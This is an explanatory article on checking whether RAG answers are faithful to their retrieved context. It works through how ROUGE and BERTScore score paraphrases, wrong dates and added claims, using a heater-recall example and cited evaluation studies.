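# Why ROUGE and BERTScore can disagree about whether an LLM answer is faithful to its retrieved context

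## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to its retrieved context?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model (LLM) answers questions using passages from a collection of documents. A search component finds the passages relevant to a question, and the system adds them to the model's prompt. The passages in the prompt are the retrieved context. According to *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026), RAG has become a default design for search assistants, customer-support bots and specialist tools in finance, healthcare and law.

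*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a small working example, an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. The app turns the nurse's question into a list of numbers and compares it with the stored lists for 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guideline documents. It puts the three closest passages into the prompt, and a compact language model, Gemma 4 E4B, writes an answer that cites them.

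A model can have the right passages in its prompt and still get a dose wrong or add a claim that no passage contains, so developers run a grounding check, which tests whether the answer stays within its retrieved context. They often use two automatic scores that are quick to compute. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, produced by a neural network, so different words with similar meanings can match. The two scores often disagree about the same answer, and which one is right depends on what counts as a grounded answer.

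### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful, or grounded, when the retrieved context supports every claim in it. An answer is correct when it is true in the world, or when it matches a known right answer. Suppose the retrieved context is a single sentence:

> The company recalled the heater in March after two units caught fire.

| | Answer | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The firm withdrew the appliance once a pair had gone up in flames. | Yes, a paraphrase |
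| B | The company recalled the heater in May after two units caught fire. | No, wrong month |
| C | Two units recalled the heater in March after the company caught fire. | No, roles swapped |
| D | The company recalled the heater in March after two units caught fire, injuring one child. | No, added claim |

Only Answer A is faithful, though it has no noun or verb in common with the passage. It also leaves out the month, but Ren counts neither omission nor refusal as unfaithfulness, because such an answer may be unhelpful but invents nothing. Answers B, C and D reuse nearly all of the passage's wording, and both ROUGE and BERTScore can rate such answers highly.

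A context can support an answer that uses different words or states something the context only implies. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning over documents, likewise treats a valid deduction from the context as faithful, such as a conclusion that combines facts from two passages. "More than one heater caught fire" would therefore be faithful to the heater passage.

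Evaluators apply different standards of faithfulness. Murugaraj and colleagues use a strict check that allows paraphrase but requires people, places, organisations and dates to agree exactly. Under the looser judge prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), an evaluation pipeline for business question answering, an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether the evidence supports an answer) marks common knowledge as supported even if the passages lack it, and gives half credit to claims the passages only partly confirm. Evaluators also differ in how much text they judge at once. If Answer D is split into three claims (a March recall, two fires, an injured child), the *WinSyn* formula gives it a score of two thirds. *TRUE* (2022), which pools eleven human-labelled datasets to compare automatic checks, gives the whole text one yes-or-no label, so D fails.

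An answer can be correct without being faithful. If a child really was hurt in one of the heater fires, Answer D is true, and the retrieved context still does not support it. Maynez and colleagues found a real case in summaries of a BBC article about the race for London mayor. The article never gave the year of the election. A GPT model that the researchers had trained on news summaries wrote "2016", which was right. (The same summary also named a Conservative MP who does not exist, so as a whole it was neither faithful nor correct.)

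*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models answer questions from their training instead of the context they are given. Each question in its benchmark, PFaithBench, has two versions of its context: one that contains the evidence, and a near copy with the key fact removed, blurred or replaced. The researchers told 39 models to answer only from the context, and otherwise to respond "I don't know". A right answer given with the altered context most likely came from the model's training, which the researchers call internal knowledge leakage. Every model showed some leakage, and within most model families the larger models showed more. Thirty-five of the 39 answered without the evidence substantially more often than they abstained when they had it. Gemma-4-31B, one of the more careful models, still answered 23% of the questions whose context lacked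 the evidence. A test that compares answers only with the known right answer would count leaked answers as successes.

An answer can also be faithful but incorrect if the documents are wrong or out of date. If the heater passage misprints the recall month as March when the recall took place in April, an answer that repeats "March" is faithful and false. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes about a thousand cases built this way. For each school-level science question, an LLM wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. A model that follows its instructions must then give the false answer.

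Models find it hard to stay faithful to a context that contradicts the real world. On PFaithBench, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B gave the answer the context supported 85% of the time when the context agreed with the real world, but only 42% of the time when the context for the same questions contradicted it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes the *FaithEval* test, also notes that models often revert to common knowledge in such cases. This makes their answers correct more often but faithful less often, so one score can't measure both correctness and faithfulness.

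Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in summaries if the result is better and still factual, since human writers also draw on background knowledge. *TRUE* counts only the supplied text as support, because judgements about the real world vary with the knowledge and beliefs of the person judging. This stricter position is the workable one for a grounding check, which compares only the answer and the retrieved context and so can't establish whether an unsupported addition is true.

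Papers agree more on the idea of faithfulness than on the words for it. *TRUE* treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. *FaithEval* uses "factual hallucination" to mean a false statement about the world, while Maynez and colleagues use it to mean an unsupported statement that happens to be true.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

In a grounding check, a hallucination is any content in an answer that the retrieved context does not support, even if it is true. Maynez and colleagues introduced the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in a human study of news summaries. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse information in the source, while extrinsic ones add information that a reader could not find in the source or infer from it.

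Summaries of one article about the London mayoral race contain both intrinsic and extrinsic errors. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, the office and the city, but Khan was a likely candidate and Boris Johnson was the mayor. This error is intrinsic because the system combined details from the article incorrectly. Another system changed Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article.

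Answer C is a purely intrinsic hallucination because it consists of exactly the passage's twelve words in a different order. The injured child in Answer D is extrinsic. Answer B is harder to classify. It contradicts a detail in the passage, which feels like misuse of the source, but it is extrinsic if we classify errors by where the material came from, because the word "May" comes from outside the passage, as "Nigel" did. Ren avoids this difficulty by sorting failures by their relation to the source. A contradiction conflicts with the context, and an unsupported addition goes beyond it. Under this scheme, B is a contradiction and D is an addition.

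Contradictions can become less common while unsupported additions become more common. Ren gave Gemma 4 the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions and used two LLM judges in sequence to find and sort the failures. Under the original prompt, the model produced 51 contradictions and 28 unsupported additions. Under a new prompt that pushed the model to give concrete clinical guidance instead of "see a doctor", contradictions fell to 44 and additions rose to 55. A check that detected only one kind of failure would have missed either the fall or the rise.

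Some later work uses the older terms more loosely. *HalluLens* classifies all of *FaithEval* as a test of intrinsic hallucination, including the questions whose context lacks the answer. An invented answer to one of those questions would be extrinsic by the original definition.

### The two meanings of "reference"

ROUGE and BERTScore were both designed to compare a text with a human-written reference. ROUGE became a standard way to score summaries against summaries written by people. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) tested its score on the output of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, also using human-written references. In question answering, the equivalent reference is an answer from a human expert.

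A grounding check uses the retrieved context as the reference text. *TRUE* does this for every score in its comparison that needs a reference. The formulas stay the same, but the scores now measure how closely the response resembles the evidence rather than a good answer. In *CCRS*, Muhamed (2025) uses separate symbols for the retrieved context, the response, and the ground-truth answer. Muhamed objects that ROUGE and BERTScore, when computed against a fixed reference text, cannot show whether the retrieved context supports the response.

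The choice of reference can reverse a result. In the BBC example, the journalist's summary also contained "2016", so a system that produces the year gets credit for it when scored against that summary but not when scored against the article. Similarly, if an expert working from a later report wrote "The recall took place in May" as the right answer to a question about the heater, Answer B would agree with that reference on the month but contradict the retrieved context. Interpreting a ROUGE or BERTScore figure therefore requires knowing which text was the reference.

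### The terms behind the scores

Both scores are computed from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, the neural network used in the original BERTScore, splits unfamiliar words into common fragments, so "reheating" might become "re", "heat" and "ing". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "Units caught fire" contains three 1-grams and two 2-grams, "units caught" and "caught fire". Lexical overlap is the share of tokens or n-grams that two texts have in common.

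An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a token, so that tokens with similar uses get similar lists. A contextual embedding also depends on the surrounding words. In a toy example with two numbers per token, "fire" in "caught fire" might get (0.6, 0.8), "flames" (0.7, 0.7), and "fire" in "fire the manager" (0.8, −0.6). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

Precision is the share of the answer that has a match in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that has a match in the answer. Take "a red heater" as the answer and "the small red heater broke" as the reference. Two tokens match, "red" and "heater". The answer has three tokens and the reference five, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

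F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here comes to 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a text cannot earn a high F1 on precision or recall alone. With the retrieved context as the reference, precision is the closer of the two to faithfulness, because unsupported material in the answer has nothing to match. Recall measures how much of the passage the answer covers, and an answer may leave most of a passage out and remain faithful.

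To check faithfulness with a score, you need a threshold below which answers are flagged as unfaithful. Suppose two faithful answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 flags only one of the unfaithful answers. A threshold of 0.8 flags both, but it also flags a faithful one. No threshold classifies all four correctly.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random faithful answer scores above a random unfaithful one. The four answers form four such pairs, and the faithful answer scores higher in three of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *TRUE* uses AUROC because a correlation averaged over whole systems is little help to a developer who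 must accept or reject each answer. Where its datasets allow, *TRUE* also tunes a threshold on one part of the data and reports accuracy on another.

Precision and recall also measure how well a hallucination detector works. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful, and its recall is the share of unfaithful answers that it flags. Lynx-70B, the detector Ren used for the first pass, had high recall but precision of only 0.36 to 0.57, because it also flagged omissions and refusals.

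Ren's attempt to filter retrieved passages gives a feel for what a middling AUROC means in practice. The score was the similarity between the question and each passage, and it separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of 0.72. Ren cites a rule of thumb that a single cutoff needs roughly 0.80 to be worth acting on. Here is what happened at three cutoffs, when about one passage in five was strictly relevant:

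| Similarity cutoff | Passages kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 36% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The loosest cutoff kept nearly all the useful passages but also a lot of irrelevant text. The strictest cutoff discarded three quarters of the useful passages, and most of what it kept was still irrelevant.

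## How does ROUGE score an answer, and why does paraphrase lower the score?

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed it as a substitute for human judges at the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a yearly series in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared summarization systems. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on that scale would take over 3,000 hours. ROUGE instead counts shared wording, without a dictionary or a model of meaning. It is still the most common score in summarization research. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found it in 79% of the recent conference papers they surveyed.

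### The formulas

For a single reference, Lin defines ROUGE-N, where N is the length of the n-grams, as a recall:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the answer) / (all n-grams of the reference)

If an n-gram appears more often in one text than in the other, ROUGE uses the smaller count as the number of matches. For example, if "the" appears five times in the answer and twice in the reference, ROUGE counts two matches.

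Software and papers now often report F1 instead of recall or alongside it. Google's *ROUGE score* is a Python package that reproduces the results of Lin's original program. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for ROUGE* describes a tool that wraps this package and returns one number per ROUGE type. The card does not specify which measure that number is, and one of its worked examples is correct only for F1 and another only for precision. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* returns precision, recall and F1, while Google Cloud's *Class Rouge (1.144.0)* still describes a recall score. The heater scores below are F1.

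ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference X of m tokens and an answer Y of n tokens:

recall R = LCS(X, Y) / m

precision P = LCS(X, Y) / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

The constant β sets the weight of recall. With β = 1, the formula is ordinary F1. For the DUC evaluations, Lin made β very large, which leaves only recall.

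When the texts have several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and combines the matches. Suppose a reference sentence has five words, one answer sentence matches words 1 and 2 in order, and another matches words 1, 3 and 5. Together they cover words 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the reference sentence scores 4/5. In Google's package, this version is rougeLsum, and rougeL treats the whole text as one sequence.

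### Lin's example

Lin uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. Like the reference, each candidate below has four tokens and three bigrams (2-grams), so its precision, recall and F1 are equal.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| the gunman police killed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/4 |

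Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three words with it ("police", "the" and "gunman") and one bigram ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them equal scores, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores the first higher because all three shared words appear in the reference's order, while only "the gunman" does in the second.

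Lin acknowledges that ROUGE-L can miss matching phrases when their order changes. If the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidate is "the gunman police killed", ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both, because their order is swapped.

The best candidate also loses a quarter of its ROUGE-1 score because the metric compares strings and counts "kill" and "killed" as entirely different words.

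### The heater answers

The reference is the heater passage from the previous section, "The company recalled the heater in March after two units caught fire", which has 12 tokens and 11 bigrams.

Answer A, the faithful paraphrase, was "The firm withdrew the appliance once a pair had gone up in flames." Three of its 13 tokens match ("the" twice and "in" once). Precision is 3/13 and recall is 3/12, so ROUGE-1 is 0.24. The matches occur in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.24. The sentences share no bigrams, so ROUGE-2 is zero.

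Answer B, which has the wrong month, was "The company recalled the heater in May after two units caught fire." Eleven of its 12 tokens match, in order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 11/12, or 0.92. Changing the month breaks the bigrams "in March" and "March after", but the other nine still match, so ROUGE-2 is 9/11, or 0.82.

| | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Yes | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
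| Answer B | No | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Any threshold that lets Answer A through also lets Answer B through.

ROUGE fails to rank the faithful answer higher even when the rewording is much lighter. Changing only "company" to "firm" in the passage gives a faithful answer that scores 0.92, 0.82 and 0.92, the same as Answer B. The scores match because the synonym and the false date each replace one token, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether the replacement changes the meaning.

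### Why paraphrase costs so much

Every synonym leaves one unmatched token in the answer and one in the reference, so it lowers both precision and recall. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), a critical review of how researchers evaluate summaries, notes more generally that exact token matching cannot credit synonymous phrases.

Paraphrase lowers ROUGE-2 more than ROUGE-1, because every word except the first and last in a sentence belongs to two bigrams. If a writer replaces five words of the heater passage, none of them first, last or next to each other, seven of the 12 tokens still match and ROUGE-1 is 0.58. Only one of the 11 bigrams still matches, so ROUGE-2 falls to 0.09.

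After a thorough paraphrase, the words that still match are mostly function words, or stopwords, such as articles and prepositions. All three matches in Answer A are stopwords. Answer A is an extreme case, but stopwords supply a large part of ROUGE in real data too. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) give the example of "Gavin bounced on the trampoline" and "Gavin was jumping on the trampoline", which share four words, including "on" and "the". They found that stopwords supplied 54.6% of the ROUGE-1 matches between machine and human summaries in a 2008 NIST evaluation, and 48.4% on a collection of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

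Deutsch and Roth also used expert annotations of the phrases in the NIST summaries. On average, only 25% of ROUGE-1 matches were between phrases marked as expressing the same information. This is a high estimate, because when a word could match more than one occurrence, they chose the match that raised the percentage. They conclude that a ROUGE score mostly reflects whether two summaries discuss the same topic.

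People summarize the same text in different words, so their summaries score low against one another. Casola and colleagues took three datasets in which several people had summarized each document, and scored every human summary against the others for that document. The average ROUGE-L scores were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Answer A's 0.24, or 24 on that scale, is close to what a competent person gets. The human scores are also low because people choose different facts to include, which doesn't affect a grounding check.

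### What stemming, synonym lists and stopword removal repair

Stemming strips word endings before the comparison, so that "killed" and "kill" become the same token. This raises "police kill the gunman" to a perfect score but doesn't change Answer A's score, because no word in Answer A is a different form of a word in the passage. Stemming is off by default in both the Hugging Face and the Lightning AI tools, so with the default settings, different verb endings lower the score, as synonyms do.

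*ROUGE 2.0* (2018) counts synonyms as matches by looking words up in WordNet, a database of English word relations. In one of its examples, this raises recall from 0.800 to 1.000. For nouns, the method also accepts hyponyms, which are more specific words, and this can be a problem in a grounding check. If the passage mentions a vehicle and the answer mentions a truck, the two could match, although nothing in the passage supports "truck".

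Synonym lists cannot capture a good deal of paraphrase. *ParaEval* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2006) gives an example from summaries of the Lockerbie case, where one has "for the Lockerbie bombing" and another has "for blowing up" followed by the place. The phrases share only one content word, "Lockerbie", and WordNet cannot connect "bombing" with "blowing up" because one is a noun and the other a verb phrase. The paper also examines 1,746 cases in one set of summaries where annotators had paired two phrases but a content word in one had no exact match in the other. In 54.48% of these cases, a program would have needed some form of paraphrase matching to find the connection.

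To fix this, they built a table of paraphrases from a parallel corpus with 218 million English words. They collected English phrases that shared a Chinese translation and counted those phrases as matches. The resulting score agreed with human judges only about as well as ROUGE did. *Neural Text Summarization* lists this method, *ROUGE 2.0* and two others, and reports that none of them was widely adopted.

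Removing stopwords stops ROUGE from giving credit for shared words like "the", but it also increases the penalty for paraphrase. Answer A's three matches are all stopwords, so its score drops to zero.

Google left stopword removal out of its ROUGE package partly because the list in Lin's program, about 600 words long, includes numbers and the names of days and months. If a list contained both "March" and "May", stopword removal would delete the only difference between Answer B and the passage, and Answer B would score 1.0.

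### Multiple references

Lin's other remedy is to collect several human-written references, score the answer against each one and keep the highest score. This works because different writers choose different words. Suppose a second person had described the heater recall as "The firm withdrew the heater after two units went up in flames." Seven of Answer A's 13 tokens would match this reference, raising its ROUGE-1 from 0.24 to 0.56.

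Casola and colleagues used ROUGE to rank summarization systems on a dataset of news summaries with 11 human references per article, repeating the ranking with different random choices of references. With one reference per article, the ranking depended heavily on which reference was chosen. ROUGE needed five to ten references per article before its rankings were as stable as BERTScore's were with one.

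In a grounding check the reference is the retrieved context, which comes in one wording. A search component may return several passages, but they usually state different facts, so a second passage rarely rephrases the sentence the answer relies on. An LLM could write rewordings of the passage. Casola and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to do this with human references, and caution that LLM text varies less than human text. A more basic problem for grounding is that somebody would have to check that each rewording is faithful to the passage before using it as evidence.

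### What Lin tested ROUGE on

Lin tested ROUGE against human judgements from the DUC evaluations of 2001 to 2003. The judges had compared each machine summary with a human-written one and estimated its coverage, meaning how much of the human summary's content it expressed. Lin computed the correlation between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average coverage scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two averages rise together along a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

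The table gives the results with one reference, no stemming and no stopword removal.

| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One document, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, about 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
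| Several documents, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE's very good correlation with human judgments of single-document summaries established its reputation. The correlation was weaker for multi-document summaries, and Lin suspected that small samples were the cause. Removing stopwords raised the correlation for ROUGE-1 on the 2001 multi-document task from 0.48 to 0.86, and using four references instead of one raised it for ROUGE-2 on the 2003 task from 0.69 to 0.79.

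Zhou and colleagues, including Lin, suggest another reason for the gap. When people or programs summarize a single article, they mostly copy phrases from it. Exact matching does well here because there is little paraphrase to miss. When an LLM answers in its own words, there is more.

The correlations are also between averages over dozens or hundreds of summaries, so a bad score for one good paraphrase has little effect on the mean. For single summaries, which are closer to what a grounding check requires, Casola and colleagues found weak or no correlation between human ratings and the scores they tested, including ROUGE. The correlation was lower for LLM summaries than for summaries from older systems.

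ROUGE's settings also greatly affect how well its scores match human judgement. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, tested every combination of n-gram type, stemming, stopword removal, averaging method, and precision, recall or F1 on the DUC 2004 data. The correlation with human assessment ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. Graham also points out that coverage is a kind of recall, so a test against coverage tends to favour the recall versions of ROUGE.

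None of these evaluations tested whether the source supported the summary. *Introduction to DUC-2002* (Over and Liggett, 2002) lists what the judges did. They answered 12 questions about matters such as capitalization, word order, missing articles and unclear pronouns. They split the human summary into short units and estimated, in steps of 20%, how much of each unit's meaning the machine summary conveyed. For sentences that matched nothing in the human summary, they judged only whether the content was relevant to that summary's subject, so an invented detail about the right subject would pass. NIST's *Evaluation basics* gives a similar list for 2001, with grammar, cohesion and organization in place of the 12 questions.

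The 2002 slides include a machine summary with the sentence "A series of rifles happened in Lodi, Sacramento, Ohio, and other places". The summary is an example of the system adding headlines, and it appears next to a chart of capitalization errors.

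## How does BERTScore score an answer, and why does it accept paraphrase?

Answer A, the faithful paraphrase of the heater passage, gets a ROUGE-1 of only 0.24, partly because ROUGE treats "firm" and "company" as unrelated strings. BERTScore compares contextual embeddings instead, so "firm" can get most of the credit for matching "company". Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to score generated text automatically without penalizing a correct sentence for its choice of words.

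### The calculation

BERTScore relies on an encoder, a neural network that reads a text and produces a contextual embedding for every token. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the encoder that gave the score its name. To compare an answer with a reference, the software does the following:

1. It splits both texts into word pieces. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. Each piece counts as one token, so a rare name that splits into several can weigh more than a common word.
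2. It runs each text through the encoder separately. The encoder is a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates every token's embedding using the other tokens in the same text.
3. It keeps the embeddings from one layer. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. For the base version of BERT this was the ninth of 12, and agreement dropped sharply in the last layers.
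4. It calculates the cosine similarity between every answer token and every reference token.
5. For each token, it finds the most similar token in the other text and records that similarity.
6. It averages the recorded similarities.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, or lists of numbers, point in the same direction. You multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of each vector. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. With the toy embeddings from the first section, "fire" in "caught fire" has a similarity of 0.99 with "flames" and 0 with "fire" in "fire the manager". ROUGE would match the two uses of "fire" but not "fire" with "flames".

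Suppose the answer has n tokens with embeddings a₁ to aₙ, and the reference has m tokens with embeddings r₁ to rₘ. The formulas are:

precision P = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(aᵢ, rⱼ)

recall R = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(aᵢ, rⱼ)

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two.

Precision takes the best match for each answer token, and recall takes the best match for each reference token. If sim were 1 for identical strings and 0 for everything else, the formulas would be almost the same as ROUGE-1's. The remaining difference is that ROUGE caps the number of matches for a repeated word, while BERTScore lets any number of tokens share the same best match.

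Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching. They also tried Word Mover's Distance, which looks for the best overall pairing and must account for every token in both texts. With the other settings equal, it gave no consistent improvement. On German-to-English translations from 2017, its correlation with human ratings was 0.655, against 0.680 for greedy matching. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) cites work in which Word Mover's Distance did better on most tasks, but notes that BERTScore remains more widely used.

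The encoder makes BERTScore slower than word counting, but it is still fast. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on one graphics card. A standard word-overlap program took 5.4 seconds.

### Answer A against the passage

The table below compares four content words from Answer A with five from the passage, using made-up similarities for illustration.

| Answer A ↓ / Passage → | company | recalled | heater | March | fire |
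|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firm | **0.88** | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| withdrew | 0.50 | **0.84** | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| appliance | 0.47 | 0.43 | **0.80** | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| flames | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 | **0.86** |

For precision, take the highest number in each row:

P = (0.88 + 0.84 + 0.80 + 0.86) / 4 = 0.845

For recall, take the highest number in each column:

R = (0.88 + 0.84 + 0.80 + 0.42 + 0.86) / 5 = 0.76

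F1 is then 0.80. ROUGE-1 on the same words is zero, because none of them match exactly.

Answer A doesn't mention the month, so "March" has no real counterpart. It still scores 0.42, because BERTScore matches every token to the most similar one in the other text, however poor the match. The omission lowers recall and doesn't affect precision, which suits a grounding check. But an invented word in the answer would also get its closest match, and would count for something like 0.4 in precision, where ROUGE would count it as zero.

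Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf), which makes rare words count for more. If M is the number of reference texts in the test set, the weight of a word piece w is:

idf(w) = −log (number of references containing w / M)

A word that occurs in every reference gets a weight of zero. Suppose there are eight references, and "company" and "March" occur in four of them, "recalled" and "fire" in two, and "heater" in one. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Weighted recall multiplies each similarity by its weight and divides by the sum of the weights:

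R = (1 × 0.88 + 2 × 0.84 + 3 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.42 + 2 × 0.86) / 9 = 0.79

Recall rises from 0.76 because "March", the poorly matched word, is one of the common ones here.

Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting sometimes helped a little with translations and sometimes didn't help. The sample run on the PyPI page for their software, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, doesn't use it. If a grounding check uses a single retrieved passage as its only reference, the idf formula gives every word in that passage a weight of zero, and weighted recall becomes zero divided by zero. The weights would have to come from a larger collection, such as all the documents the system can search.

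### Why "recalled" and "withdrew" lie close together

Devlin and colleagues trained the encoder, BERT, on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, without giving it a list of synonyms. In the main training task, the program picks 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, and the network has to predict each one from the words on both sides.

Both "recalled" and "withdrew" fit the gap in "The company ___ the heater after two units caught fire." Across billions of words, the two verbs appear in many of the same surroundings, with companies before them and faulty products after them. To predict missing words well, the network has to give both verbs a high probability in such gaps. When one of the verbs is visible and a neighbouring word is missing, either verb is a similar clue to the missing word. Giving the two verbs similar embeddings is an efficient way to make both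 kinds of prediction.

BERTScore doesn't mask any words, since it needs an embedding for each word in the text. Devlin and colleagues partly prepared the network for this by leaving the original word in place at one in ten of the positions chosen for prediction. At another one in ten, they substituted a random word. *RoBERTa* (2019), which describes the family of encoders that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English, keeps the same training task but chooses new positions each time the network sees a text.

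Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, tested directly whether words that can replace each other get similar embeddings. Ferret took a sentence, replaced one noun with another, and compared the embeddings at that position. One sentence began "Since the 1946 disaster there have been 15 tsunami in the Pacific". With "catastrophe" in place of "disaster", the similarity was 0.89, and with the vaguer "misfortune" it was 0.55. (These two figures come from ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT.)

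Ferret repeated this on about 41,000 sentences. Each original noun had a list of candidates that included, on average, two synonyms, along with broader, narrower and other related terms. BERT's eighth layer ranked a synonym first in 36.7% of sentences, against 5.3% for a random ranking. The layer strongly preferred synonyms, though another kind of word came first in most sentences. Because the test covered only nouns, it supports the explanation for the verbs "recalled" and "withdrew" only indirectly.

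The same training also gives opposites similar embeddings. "The weather was hot" and "the weather was cold" are equally good sentences, so the fill-in-the-gap exercise does little to separate the two adjectives. Ferret often found an antonym at the top of the ranking, such as "inaction" for "action". Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, describe this as a known problem for all kinds of embeddings, including contextual ones.

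Diera and Scherp's experiment suggests that language models, at least the larger ones, hold information about opposites. They trained a simple classifier to identify the relation between two words from a model's internal states. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than BERT, the classifier recognized up to 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs. BERTScore has no such classifier and reduces each pair of embeddings to one cosine similarity, which can barely reflect the difference between "hot" and "cold".

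### How much paraphrase it accepts

Zhang and colleagues introduce the score with the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" is a paraphrase, and "people like visiting places abroad" is about something else. They use the example against two older word-matching scores, and ROUGE fails on it as well:

| Candidate | Matching words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
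|---|---|---|---|---|
| people like visiting places abroad | people, like | 2/5 | 2/4 | 0.44 |
| consumers prefer imported cars | cars | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

BERTScore can match "consumers" with "people", "prefer" with "like" and "imported" with "foreign". The candidate about travel matches "people" and "like" exactly but has no word close to "cars".

Real translations give a more mixed picture. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their closeness to a human reference, first using human ratings, then BERTScore, and then BLEU, a word-overlap score that is standard in machine translation. These are three of the pairs on which the rankings differed most, with rank 1 as the closest:

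| Reference | Translation | People | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs | Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000 | 119 | 39 | 441 |
| There are, indeed, multiple variables at play. | In fact, several variables play a role. | 30 | 446 | 552 |
| Currently the majority of staff are men. | At the moment the men predominate among the staff. | 77 | 525 | 553 |

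BERTScore did well on the first paraphrase, which keeps the sentence structure and changes a few words. It ranked the other two near the bottom, although people judged them very close to the reference. Those two restructure the whole sentence, so many of their words have no single counterpart in the reference. BERTScore also failed to match 5ft 11in with 1.80 metres, which is the same height. Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs because the rankings disagreed, so the pairs don't show how often such disagreements occur.

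Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested BERTScore on German sentences that each had two correct English translations and one or two faulty ones. With one correct translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the other correct translation above every faulty one 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU.

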